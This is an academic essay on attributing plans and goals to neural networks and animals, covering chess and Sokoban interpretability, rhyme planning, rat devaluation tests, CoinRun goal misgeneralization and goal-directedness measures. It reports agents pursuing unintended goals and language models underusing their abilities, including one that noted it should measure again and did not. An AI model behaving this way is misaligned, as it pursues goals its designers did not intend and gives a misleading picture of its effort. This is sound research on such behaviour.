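A chess player who sacrifices a knight usually must look ahead to the moves that follow. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues looked for this ability in Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. Leela normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. They studied the network alone, which chooses a move from the current position in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network could solve but a weaker version could not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4.

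The network has separate activations for each square of the board, so Jenner and colleagues could patch one square at a time. They made a second version of each puzzle with a small change, such as an extra piece, which altered the network's choice but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activity for one square from the changed puzzle into the original, and measured how much this reduced the log odds of the right move,

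ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the move. In layer 10, patching the square of the third move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which is enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square of the first move, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, which would turn 50% into 37%.

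They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. The head has 4,096 links between pairs of squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, cutting only the link between those two squares lowered the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5, a much larger effect than cutting all the other links together. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe of an untrained network.

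These results are hard to explain if the network judges a move only by how it looks on the current board, because h4 matters before any piece has moved there. They don't show that the network compares lines of play, since Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line in each puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. In puzzles with two roughly equal first moves, patching the square of the later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and, more weakly, from the seventh.

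However, the network relied on different attention heads depending on which moves landed on the same square and whether the line ended in checkmate. Cruz admits that the network could be doing sophisticated pattern matching rather than true planning. It might have learned thousands of patterns such as "a sacrifice here allows mate there". Patching the square for the mate would then make the network less likely to choose the sacrifice, even if it had never worked through the moves in between.

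An inner plan also doesn't determine what the network will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the same network would have chosen at each layer if the later layers had added nothing. In 8,648 puzzles, it had the right move at an intermediate layer but finally chose a different one. Its look-ahead worked much as usual in these puzzles. Of the solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the right move with a quieter one. When the researchers steered it to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The same change made it fail some puzzles it had previously solved, but it gained about four for each one it lost.

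The winning line in these puzzles is more like a line a player considers and rejects than a plan. Yet the network also has an output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the puzzles this estimate was higher after the right move than after the move the network chose. You could say the network believes the sacrifice is better but plays safe anyway, or that it has no single opinion about the two moves. The steering experiment helps explain why the network chose the quieter move, but it doesn't show which of these attributions is right.

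### Editing a route in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. One bad push can make a level impossible, so planning helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without a built-in model of how the game works. They say an agent is planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is guided by them when it acts.

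They trained probes to predict, from the agent's internal activity, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Squares where the agent would not do one of these things were labelled "never" for that action. To label the squares for training, they had to watch the agent play each level to the end, so even this method of reading a plan from internal activity depended on observing behaviour.

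The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew backwards from the targets as well as forwards from the boxes. In some levels, an unworkable route appeared first and a longer, workable one replaced it. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the arrows predicted its actions more accurately.

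To test whether the arrows guided the agent, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short route and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. In 200 levels where the routes were for the agent itself, it solved the level by the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on which layer they changed. In another 200 levels, where the routes were for a box, it did so in 56–81%. The comparison with random patterns of similar size was necessary because these sometimes produced the detour too, in 28–34% of cases in the first set of levels and 4–32% in the second.

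Nothing on the board had changed, so a reflex that responded only to the visible level would have kept the agent on the short route. The agent also still had to get every box onto a target, so the steering hadn't just disrupted it. But Bush and colleagues renewed the "never" pattern at every step, so the agent could have been avoiding squares that it represented as closed, without having a plan for the whole route. The paper illustrates cases in which the arrows changed to form the new route, as you'd expect from a change of plan.

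The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples of routes that improved. One broader result also supports the claim. At about the stage in training when the probes could read the agent's routes well, the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time. This is a correlation, but it would be a strange coincidence if the routes had nothing to do with how the agent used that time.

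### Planning a rhyme

Language models write a word or part of a word at a time. A model could therefore write a rhyming couplet by choosing the rhyming word only when it reached the end of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote couplets this way. When they gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

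Researchers used a second network to break a language model's activity down into features, patterns that each respond mostly to one concept. At the line break, before the model had written the second line of a rhyming poem, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed "rabbit" there, the model could write "His hunger was a powerful habit", which changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In a sample of 25 poems, they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

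Pure improvisation can't explain this, because a change at the line break affected the whole line. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because their method missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) also point out in *What's the plan?* that the evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model, which outside researchers cannot inspect.

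Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why decoding a future word from a model's activity isn't enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can probably predict its later outputs, but the task doesn't require a plan. For planning, they require an internal state that causes the model both to produce the future word (forward planning) and to choose earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning).

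A simpler task meets both conditions. The Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", in preparation for "accountant". In cases like this, turning off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely. When smaller models had wrongly chosen "a", making those features five times as strong raised the probability of "an". The features seemed just to represent the word, and weren't specific to planning. They were part of a plan because of how the model used them, which fits Chalmers's distinction between a content and a system's attitude to it. By contrast, Hanna and Ameisen found that when Qwen-3 models wrote couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom chose the earlier words to suit it.

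Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, give a particularly clear example of information that a model contains but does not use. They examined three families of language model. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme much better than a probe at the first word of the new line. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Google's Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the completions switched to the new rhyme. In every other model the effect was close to zero, while making the same replacement at the last word of the first line worked well. Those models apparently kept drawing on that word and made little use of the information at the line break.

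This seems to conflict with Maar and colleagues' conclusion that planning is universal in the 23 models they tested, which had 1 to 32 billion parameters. They changed each model's rhyme by adding the average difference between its activations on lines with one rhyme and on lines with another. But they could add this difference at either the line break or the last word of the first line, whichever worked better. If it worked at the last word, the model may simply have been reading a different rhyme from the first line, as it would if someone had changed the word on the page.

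Another test by Maar and colleagues gives better evidence of planning. They deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. In all the models, this word rhymed with the deleted line more often than chance, so the remaining words of the second line must have been leading towards the rhyme. Many models seem to prepare for a rhyme to some extent, but few seem to store it at the line break and use it to write the next line.

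### Whether a strategy needs an inner counterpart

All these experiments look for a state that stands for something particular, such as a square, a route or a word. A strategy may be harder to find. In a 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, Dennett recalls a chess program's designer saying that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because opponents could usually expect to chase that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit emerged from steps that each had a different function. Dennett saw no reason to expect a more direct relation between people's beliefs and the processes in their brains.

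Suppose a chess program scores each position by counting the squares its pieces attack. A queen in the middle of the board attacks more squares than any other piece, so the program will tend to bring its queen out early. A programmer who searched the code for a rule about queens would find only the instructions for counting attacked squares.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that the example is compatible with his view that thinking consists of operations on inner representations. A machine must represent whatever its operations work on, which for a chess program means actual and possible positions of the pieces. It doesn't have to represent the rules those operations follow. If the program consults a rule about queens as one of its steps, the rule must be written somewhere inside it. If it never consults such a rule, the thought about queens doesn't occur in it and so can't cause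 anything. Fodor held that a thought can't be a cause unless the system explicitly represents its content.

I think Fodor is right that the queen example doesn't refute his theory. The drawback is that a good prediction of how the program will play then doesn't describe any belief that causes its moves. Dennett accepts the attribution because the prediction succeeds, and he doesn't require a single state that corresponds to it.

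The chess network has examples of both. It represents the later moves in a puzzle, and these representations affect its choice, so they are the kind of state Fodor expects to find. Its preference for safe moves is more like the early queen. Sandmann and colleagues could weaken that preference by steering, but they calculated the steering pattern from a human-designed measure of threats in another chess program, and they don't know how the network produces the preference. Their success shows that something in the network's activity affects how safely it plays, but not that the network consults a rule about safety.

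Interventions could sometimes reveal whether a strategy corresponds to a distinct part of a program's mechanism. If the imaginary chess program brought its queen out early because of a separate rule about queens, deleting that rule would stop the habit without changing how the program moves its other pieces. If the habit comes from counting attacked squares, changing the count to remove it would also affect the bishops and rooks. The two programs might differ in this way even if they played the same opening moves in every game.

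A failure to find an inner counterpart is harder to interpret. Dennett suggests that nature achieves good design partly through "locally uninterpretable activity", in which parts that weren't originally for anything come to play small roles in a widely distributed process. If a strategy arises in this way, researchers could change one part after another without finding it. Ma and Rui's negative result is more convincing than such a failed search, because they also found the place where patching did change the rhyme. The designer who complained about the rival's queen could discover the rival's strategy more easily by watching it play.

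## Tests of goals that change the circumstances

Watching a system can reveal its strategy only if a system with a different strategy would have behaved differently. A rat that presses a lever and gets food may press because it wants the food, or out of habit whenever it sees the lever. As long as the food keeps coming, both explanations predict the same behaviour. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something that would affect the rat's behaviour under one explanation but not the other. Psychologists developed such tests for animals, and AI researchers have since used similar ones on agents that play video games.

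### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then taught some of the rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and others to dislike the free food, by letting them eat it and making them ill with an injection of lithium chloride (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005, *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*). When the rats were given the lever again, pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than those that disliked the free food.

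The test had to leave out the food. If the lever had still delivered pellets, a rat could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something unpleasant, and even a habit would have weakened. Without pellets, the rats could press less only by combining two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced this food and that this food was now unpleasant. The free food ruled out a general loss of appetite as the explanation for the difference, since rats in both groups had acquired an aversion and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

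During training, a rat that sees a lever, presses it and eats looks the same whether the pressing is a habit or goal-directed. If it is a habit, past rewards have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, and the food plays no further part. Spoiling the food leaves that link intact, so the rat should keep pressing. If the pressing is goal-directed, the rat presses because it expects the food and wants it, so it should press less once it no longer wants the food. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes the difference as whether the animal acts with a representation of the goal in memory.

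The same action can change from goal-directed to habitual. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, Adams first found that rats with moderate training press the lever less when researchers spoil the food, whereas rats with much more training carry on as before. Attributing a goal to a rat may therefore be correct early in training and wrong later, even though the rat's movements look the same.

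*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* provides an example of a habit. After the researchers spoiled the food for the rats in this experiment, the rats visited the food tray less often, so the treatment had evidently made them dislike the food. But it had no effect on how often they pressed the lever.

### Testing for a belief and a desire

A rat that passes this test seems to have both a belief that pressing the lever produces the food and a desire for the food. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a criterion they had proposed in 1990. They hold that researchers should explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires only when experiments show that the action comes from a belief about what it will cause, combined rationally with a desire for that result. Researchers must therefore test for the desire by changing the value of the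 result, as Adams and Dickinson did, and for the belief by changing whether the action produces the result.

Pigeons fail one version of the second test. A pigeon learns that a small visual signal comes before food, and it pecks at the signal. The experimenter then withholds the food whenever the pigeon pecks. A pigeon that wanted food and understood what its pecking did would learn to keep away. Instead, it pecks, gets no food and gradually loses interest in the signal. Once it stops pecking, food follows the signal again, and the pigeon starts pecking again. Heyes and Dickinson show one bird going through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

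Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff, who criticized Heyes and Dickinson, had suggested that an animal in such an experiment might reasonably go on believing that approaching the food works, because it still gets food some of the time. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon gets food only when it doesn't peck. Getting food this way leads the pigeon to peck again, which is hard to describe as acting on a belief about how to get food.

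Failing a test is weaker evidence than passing it. Rats that have learned to work for a sugar solution while hungry may not change their behaviour when researchers make them thirsty instead. This could be because they are acting from habit, but they may only lack experience of what the solution is worth when they are thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson found that rats do change their behaviour if they have previously had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson accept that a failure can mean either that the behaviour isn't based on beliefs and desires or that the experimenter changed the wrong thing.

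Researchers have a similar dispute about whether rats made ill by a food must taste it again before they will work less for it. Balleine and Dickinson found that they must, while Robert Rescorla found that they need not. Balleine and colleagues suggest that the answer depends on how close the action is to the food. They trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get a sugar solution. After a single illness, the rats cut back on the second action but not the first. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the solution again after the illness also did less of the first action. A change in the solution's value could therefore affect the two actions differently, even though both would appear to an observer to serve the same goal.

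Long training has less regular effects than the early experiments suggested. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that, even after at least 100 training sessions, rats pressed a lever less for alcohol once the researchers had reduced its value. Some rats had become less sensitive to the change by then, but others had become more sensitive. By contrast, the rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* were sensitive after one session and had lost their sensitivity by the sixth. Each trial in that experiment began when the lever slid into the cage, and this signal may have encouraged a habit.

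The effect in animals with little training looks better supported. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, each mouse took the test twice, and those with limited training pressed less after drinking their fill of the flavour they had worked for than after drinking a different flavour. So the test still seems sound, and researchers still need to run it, because they can't infer from the amount of training alone whether an animal is acting out of habit.

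### The wasp and the cricket

Heyes and Dickinson argue that tests for beliefs and desires must use situations that differ from an animal's natural ones. Evolution has fitted the animal's behaviour to its normal surroundings, so the behaviour will look rational there whether or not the animal has any beliefs.

A digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* is the standard example. She brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. In the popular version, she does this every time, once forty times in a row, and never pulls the cricket straight in. Dennett used the example for about thirty years, and Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mindless routines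 that look intelligent.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) shows that the evidence was mixed from the start. The French naturalist Henri Fabre repeated the trick forty times on one wasp, but he also reported that wasps of the same species in another colony soon dragged the cricket straight in, some after only two or three attempts. George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on three days, and each time she abandoned the routine after no more than seven repeats. Philosophers later quoted a 1963 account by the engineer Dean Wooldridge. He probably took the story from a book that mentioned the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left it out.

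The most systematic study Keijzer describes is Jane Brockmann's, published in 1985. She tested 31 wasps, moving each one's prey to up to 15 positions around the burrow. Twelve wasps repeated the routine all 15 times, ten broke out of it, five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons. The results varied even within one species, so the test doesn't settle whether the wasps follow a fixed routine.

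The repeated visits are also hard to interpret. Walter Teschner, who studied other digger wasps in the 1950s, pointed out that some of them go into the burrow to turn round, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Such a wasp can't skip the visit without learning a new way to turn. Brockmann thought the repeated visits were almost certainly useful, because prey can easily get stuck in the burrow. A wasp that goes in fifteen times may be taking a sensible precaution each time.

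However, this doesn't establish that the wasp has a goal. Heyes and Dickinson would reply that useful behaviour is evidence of good design by evolution, and that what matters is whether the individual animal reasons about what it is doing. One of Teschner's wasps provides more relevant evidence. The wasp's burrow was on a steep slope, and six times the caterpillar slipped away before she could turn and grab it. On the seventh attempt she held it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. This looks like a new means to the same end, although it is a single observation and we don't know what she would have done if that had failed.

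### The agents that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

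The agents still moved through the levels competently. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in new circumstances but uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck, dies or does nothing sensible.

In the training levels, an agent that reached the coin also reached the end of the level, so it earned the same reward whichever it was aiming for. Training changes a network in response to its rewards, and these rewards didn't favour one goal over the other. Langosco and colleagues think the agent learned to move right because that was easier to learn. Watching the agent on more levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped an observer tell which goal it had, because both attributions would have correctly predicted what it did.

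When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the original experiment and also found that agents that had seen the coin only in the rightmost 20% of the level during training learned to find it anywhere. These results show how to train an agent to seek the coin. They are about different agents, so the test with moved coins was still needed to show that the original agents didn't seek it.

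Moving the coin ruled it out as the agents' goal, but they might have wanted either to go right or to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. All 114 times that an agent reached it, the agent went through and kept going right. They also examined the critic, a part of the system that estimates how much reward to expect. Its estimates were highest when the agent was just in front of the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The agents' movements thus suggested that their goal was to go right, while the critic's estimates suggested that it was to reach the wall.

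An agent's success rate can be a poor guide to its goal. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent of this kind got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A program that chose at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The coin is often in the way of an agent moving right. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava better, and the researchers saw it carry on past the coin and jump against the right-hand wall.

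### Putting a number on goal-directedness

Each of these tests compares a few candidate goals that the researchers thought of in advance. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a more general measure based on Dennett's intentional stance. By this measure, a system is goal-directed towards something to the extent that assuming it pursues that thing predicts its choices better than random guessing.

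They represent a goal by a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They then construct a family of model agents that pursue the goal with different degrees of skill. Each model is as random as it can be while still achieving a given average utility, so that it includes no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single choice among n options, the score is

G = max E[log m(d | s)] − log(1/n).

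Here s is the situation, d is the option the system chooses, and m(d | s) is the probability a model gives to that option. E is the average over what the system actually does, and the maximum is over all models in the family. For a series of choices, the scores add up.

Take a mouse with cheese to its left or its right, which turns towards the cheese 9 times in 10. Of the models that pursue cheese, the one that predicts this mouse best also turns towards the cheese with probability 0.9. With logarithms to base 2, which give an answer in bits, its average log probability is

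0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 ≈ −0.47.

Random guessing between two options gives log₂ ½ = −1, so the mouse scores −0.47 − (−1) = 0.53 bits. A mouse that always turned towards the cheese would score 1 bit, and one that turned at random would score 0. In MacDermott and colleagues' own example, the mouse turns towards the cheese 8 times in 10. They use natural logarithms and get 0.19 out of a possible 0.69, or about 0.28 bits out of 1.

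The score measures how much a system's behaviour depends on a goal, whether the system pursues the goal or avoids it. A mouse that avoided the cheese 9 times in 10 would also score 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score can be made negative for systems that do worse than chance.

The score also depends on how demanding the goal is. MacDermott and colleagues showed this in a small grid world with a cliff, where they gradually enlarged the target area and calculated the score of an agent that always acted optimally. The score fell as the target grew, because more ways of moving about would have reached it. Yet the agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so it still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching just those squares. The researchers therefore describe the score as a measure of evidence, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean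 that a system has no goal.

They list other limits of the score. It depends on which outcomes researchers choose to consider, and it will be misleadingly low if the system is pursuing something they didn't think of. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation also gets a perfect score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Researchers can't calculate the score from a record of behaviour alone, because they need to be able to run other policies in the same environment. The score also applies only to the circumstances in which they measure it. On CoinRun's training levels, an agent would get practically the same score for seeking the coin as for seeking the end of the level, since the two always came together. The score makes the comparison between goals precise, but researchers still have to think of moving the coin to tell these two apart.

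### Whether such a measure can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard, who had tried and failed to read goals from networks' raw weights, also object to measuring goals by behaviour. Their first example is a mouse in a grid that contains no cheese. No route is better than any other for getting cheese, so wandering at random is as good as the best strategy, and the mouse scores 0 for pursuing cheese however it behaves. A similar problem arises if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

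A score of 0 seems reasonable if it means only that these circumstances provide no evidence. But the example shows that the measure leaves out relevant history. Adams and Dickinson's rats were in a cage with no food, where pressing the lever achieved nothing. Their behaviour there was better evidence of their goal than anything they had done while the lever worked, because the researchers could compare two groups with different histories. A score calculated from the test session alone would not take those histories into account.

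Their second objection is that a goal can be described more or less finely. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese now but not later. A tennis player may want to win the match or to win it within a certain time. Langosco and colleagues met the same problem when they trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. Nobody watching it during training could have known whether to describe its goal by colour or by shape. When they then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of the 102 cases they counted.

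More tests can narrow the description. Adams and Dickinson showed that their rats were working for one food in particular, since spoiling the other one had less effect. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this has no obvious end, because someone can add a condition that the tests didn't vary to any description that has survived so far.

The third objection concerns systems that respond to one another. MacDermott and colleagues represent a system's situation with a causal diagram that must not contain loops. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mice that both smell the cheese and watch each other while deciding where to go. Each mouse's choice depends on the other's, which creates a loop. If they are competing and one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can be used to analyse such cases, but researchers must first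 assume either that the mice are cooperating or that they are competing, which is part of what the researchers wanted to find out. The amount of calculation also grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and several attributions can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. They accept that the measures may still be useful, as long as researchers are open about their assumptions. They would observe how AI systems behave in realistic simulations with other agents instead of trying to measure goals.

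Not all of the objections support such a strong conclusion. If a calculation is too long to carry out, an attribution is harder to justify, but it may still be true. The dependence on a choice of outcomes is more serious, but once researchers have fixed the outcomes and circumstances, the mouse's score of 0.53 bits is not a matter of opinion. Rajcic and Søgaard think that anyone who follows Dennett must give up objectivity altogether, though Dennett himself did not. The objections do show that a score is meaningful only relative to the goals and circumstances that the researchers considered.

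### Separating willingness from ability

A system may also behave as if it didn't care about a goal when it is merely bad at reaching it. A weak chess player who is trying hard to win may lose as often as a strong one who isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses. Their measure is

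GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀),

where R is the model's average performance on a task, R₀ is the performance of random choices, and R\* is the best performance possible for a system with the model's abilities. A model that does as well as it can scores 1, even if it does badly.

Everitt and colleagues tested language models on tasks with simulated blocks. In one, the model had to choose two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, to build the tallest possible tower. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%, so it needed to repeat them. To find R\*, they had the model estimate the height of one block in a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated builder's towers 17 cm and the model's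 16 cm, the model would score (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

None of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fully used its abilities on this task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one case, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them. The length of the larger task's text did not explain the drop in performance.

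The results also separate willingness from success. When models had to plan and build two towers of nearly equal height, with random errors and distractions added, none did it perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very highly on the measure, because they built about as well as they did when building was their only task. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect builders in isolation but did no better than the others on the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a stable property of each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, though not to near its full ability, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse.

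These scores are a poor guide to current models, which are far more capable. The models that reasoned at length before answering were also hard to evaluate systematically, because they often invented the environment's responses. The method has more lasting value. Rajcic and Søgaard think it could in principle deal with some of their puzzles, such as whether a stone that never moves towards cheese doesn't want it or just can't move.

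The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the model understands how the smaller tasks fit into the larger one. Otherwise, poor planning will look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always understood this, though on three of the four tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The second is that the smaller tasks demand less motivation than the larger one. If a model didn't try on them either, the researchers would underestimate its ability and overestimate its willingness.

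The scores also cover only the goal stated in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short and finish quickly. A model that fully pursued those goals would take few measurements, build a poor tower, and get the same low score as a model that pursued no goal.

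## How far behaviour alone can settle beliefs and goals

Two models can get the same low score for different reasons, and further tests might tell them apart. But some competing attributions would fit a system's behaviour equally well even if researchers knew what it would do in every possible situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this for goals in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers what people want from what they do. Most versions of the method assume that people choose the best action, perhaps with some random errors. But people make systematic mistakes, so the computer has to infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it.

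### One pattern of behaviour, several goals

Armstrong and Mindermann use three terms. A policy, π, specifies what someone does in every situation. A reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, and represents what she wants. A planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and represents all her rationality and all her biases. A planner and a reward function fit her behaviour if

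p(R) = π.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" assumes that the observer already knows a person's whole policy, π, which specifies what she would do in every situation. No further experiment on her behaviour could add anything, yet every reward function still fits. This is because a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, could produce π whatever reward function it receives.

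Take a mouse that always turns towards cheese. At least four descriptions fit it.

| What the mouse wants | How it chooses |
|---|---|
| Cheese | It does what will best get it what it wants |
| To avoid cheese | It does what will be worst for getting it what it wants |
| Nothing | It follows a fixed rule of turning towards cheese |
| To make exactly the turns it makes | It does what will best get it what it wants |

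The mouse that wants to avoid cheese is an example of a general trick. For any planner p, define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π.

Every description of an agent therefore has a twin with the opposite wants, and the twin behaves in exactly the same way.

Spoiling the food, as Adams and Dickinson did, doesn't settle what a rat wants. Their rats pressed the lever less after the food had made them ill, which makes sense if they had wanted the food and then stopped wanting it. But a rat that hated the food and always did what it expected to hate would also press less if the illness had made it like the food. This second explanation is absurd, but the lever presses alone don't rule it out.

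### Why simplicity doesn't help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that specifies a person's wants and her planner also specifies her policy, since a computer can get the policy by applying the planner to the wants. So no description that fits can be much shorter than the policy. The strange descriptions are hardly longer than the policy. To describe the agent that wants nothing, a programmer writes the policy and adds a reward of zero for everything. To describe the agent that wants to do exactly what it does, she adds a reward of 1 for each action in the policy and 0 for every other action. The description of the twin with the opposite wants is longer than the sensible description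 by little more than two minus signs.

The sensible description is probably much longer than the strange ones, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue this without proving it. It has to include the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible description also depends on judgements that the policy doesn't settle. People disagree about which choices are rational in standard puzzles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side.

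The result depends on the programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible description is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign, take little code. They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference. Requiring the wants and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude the strange descriptions in the table, but it would not exclude a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in all others.

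Acting on a mistaken belief about the reward could be harmful. Someone who thought the mouse hated cheese would take the cheese away to help it. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Where the extra assumptions come from

People constantly attribute wants to one another, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the two call "normative assumptions", which go beyond a preference for simplicity and aren't learned from observation. These assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, assuming that animals usually do what serves their wants rules out the explanation that the mouse hates cheese, but not the explanation that it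 wants to make exactly the turns it makes. To rule that out, we need to assume something about the wants themselves, such as that mice care more about food than about particular movements.

Lewis's rationalization principle is an assumption of this kind, and he took it from common sense. Dennett relied on biology, since natural selection should have given animals desires that suit their needs. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that biology is enough to infer what people want. Some researchers explain human biases as good choices for a brain with limited computing power in our ancestors' environment. Inferring people's goals from this explanation would require assuming that those goals roughly match what evolution selects for, which Armstrong and Mindermann think is certainly false.

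Assuming too much rationality causes a different problem. If someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, a computer programmed to treat her as nearly rational will infer that she wanted the result.

When two combinations of beliefs and goals explain the same behaviour, a system's mechanism can sometimes show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds a particular pair of tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Instead of folding, Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want the money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and be relying on his confidence as a sign that he will. If Alice were following a program, reading it could show which explanation is right. The program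 might estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it is above a half, or estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it is below a half.

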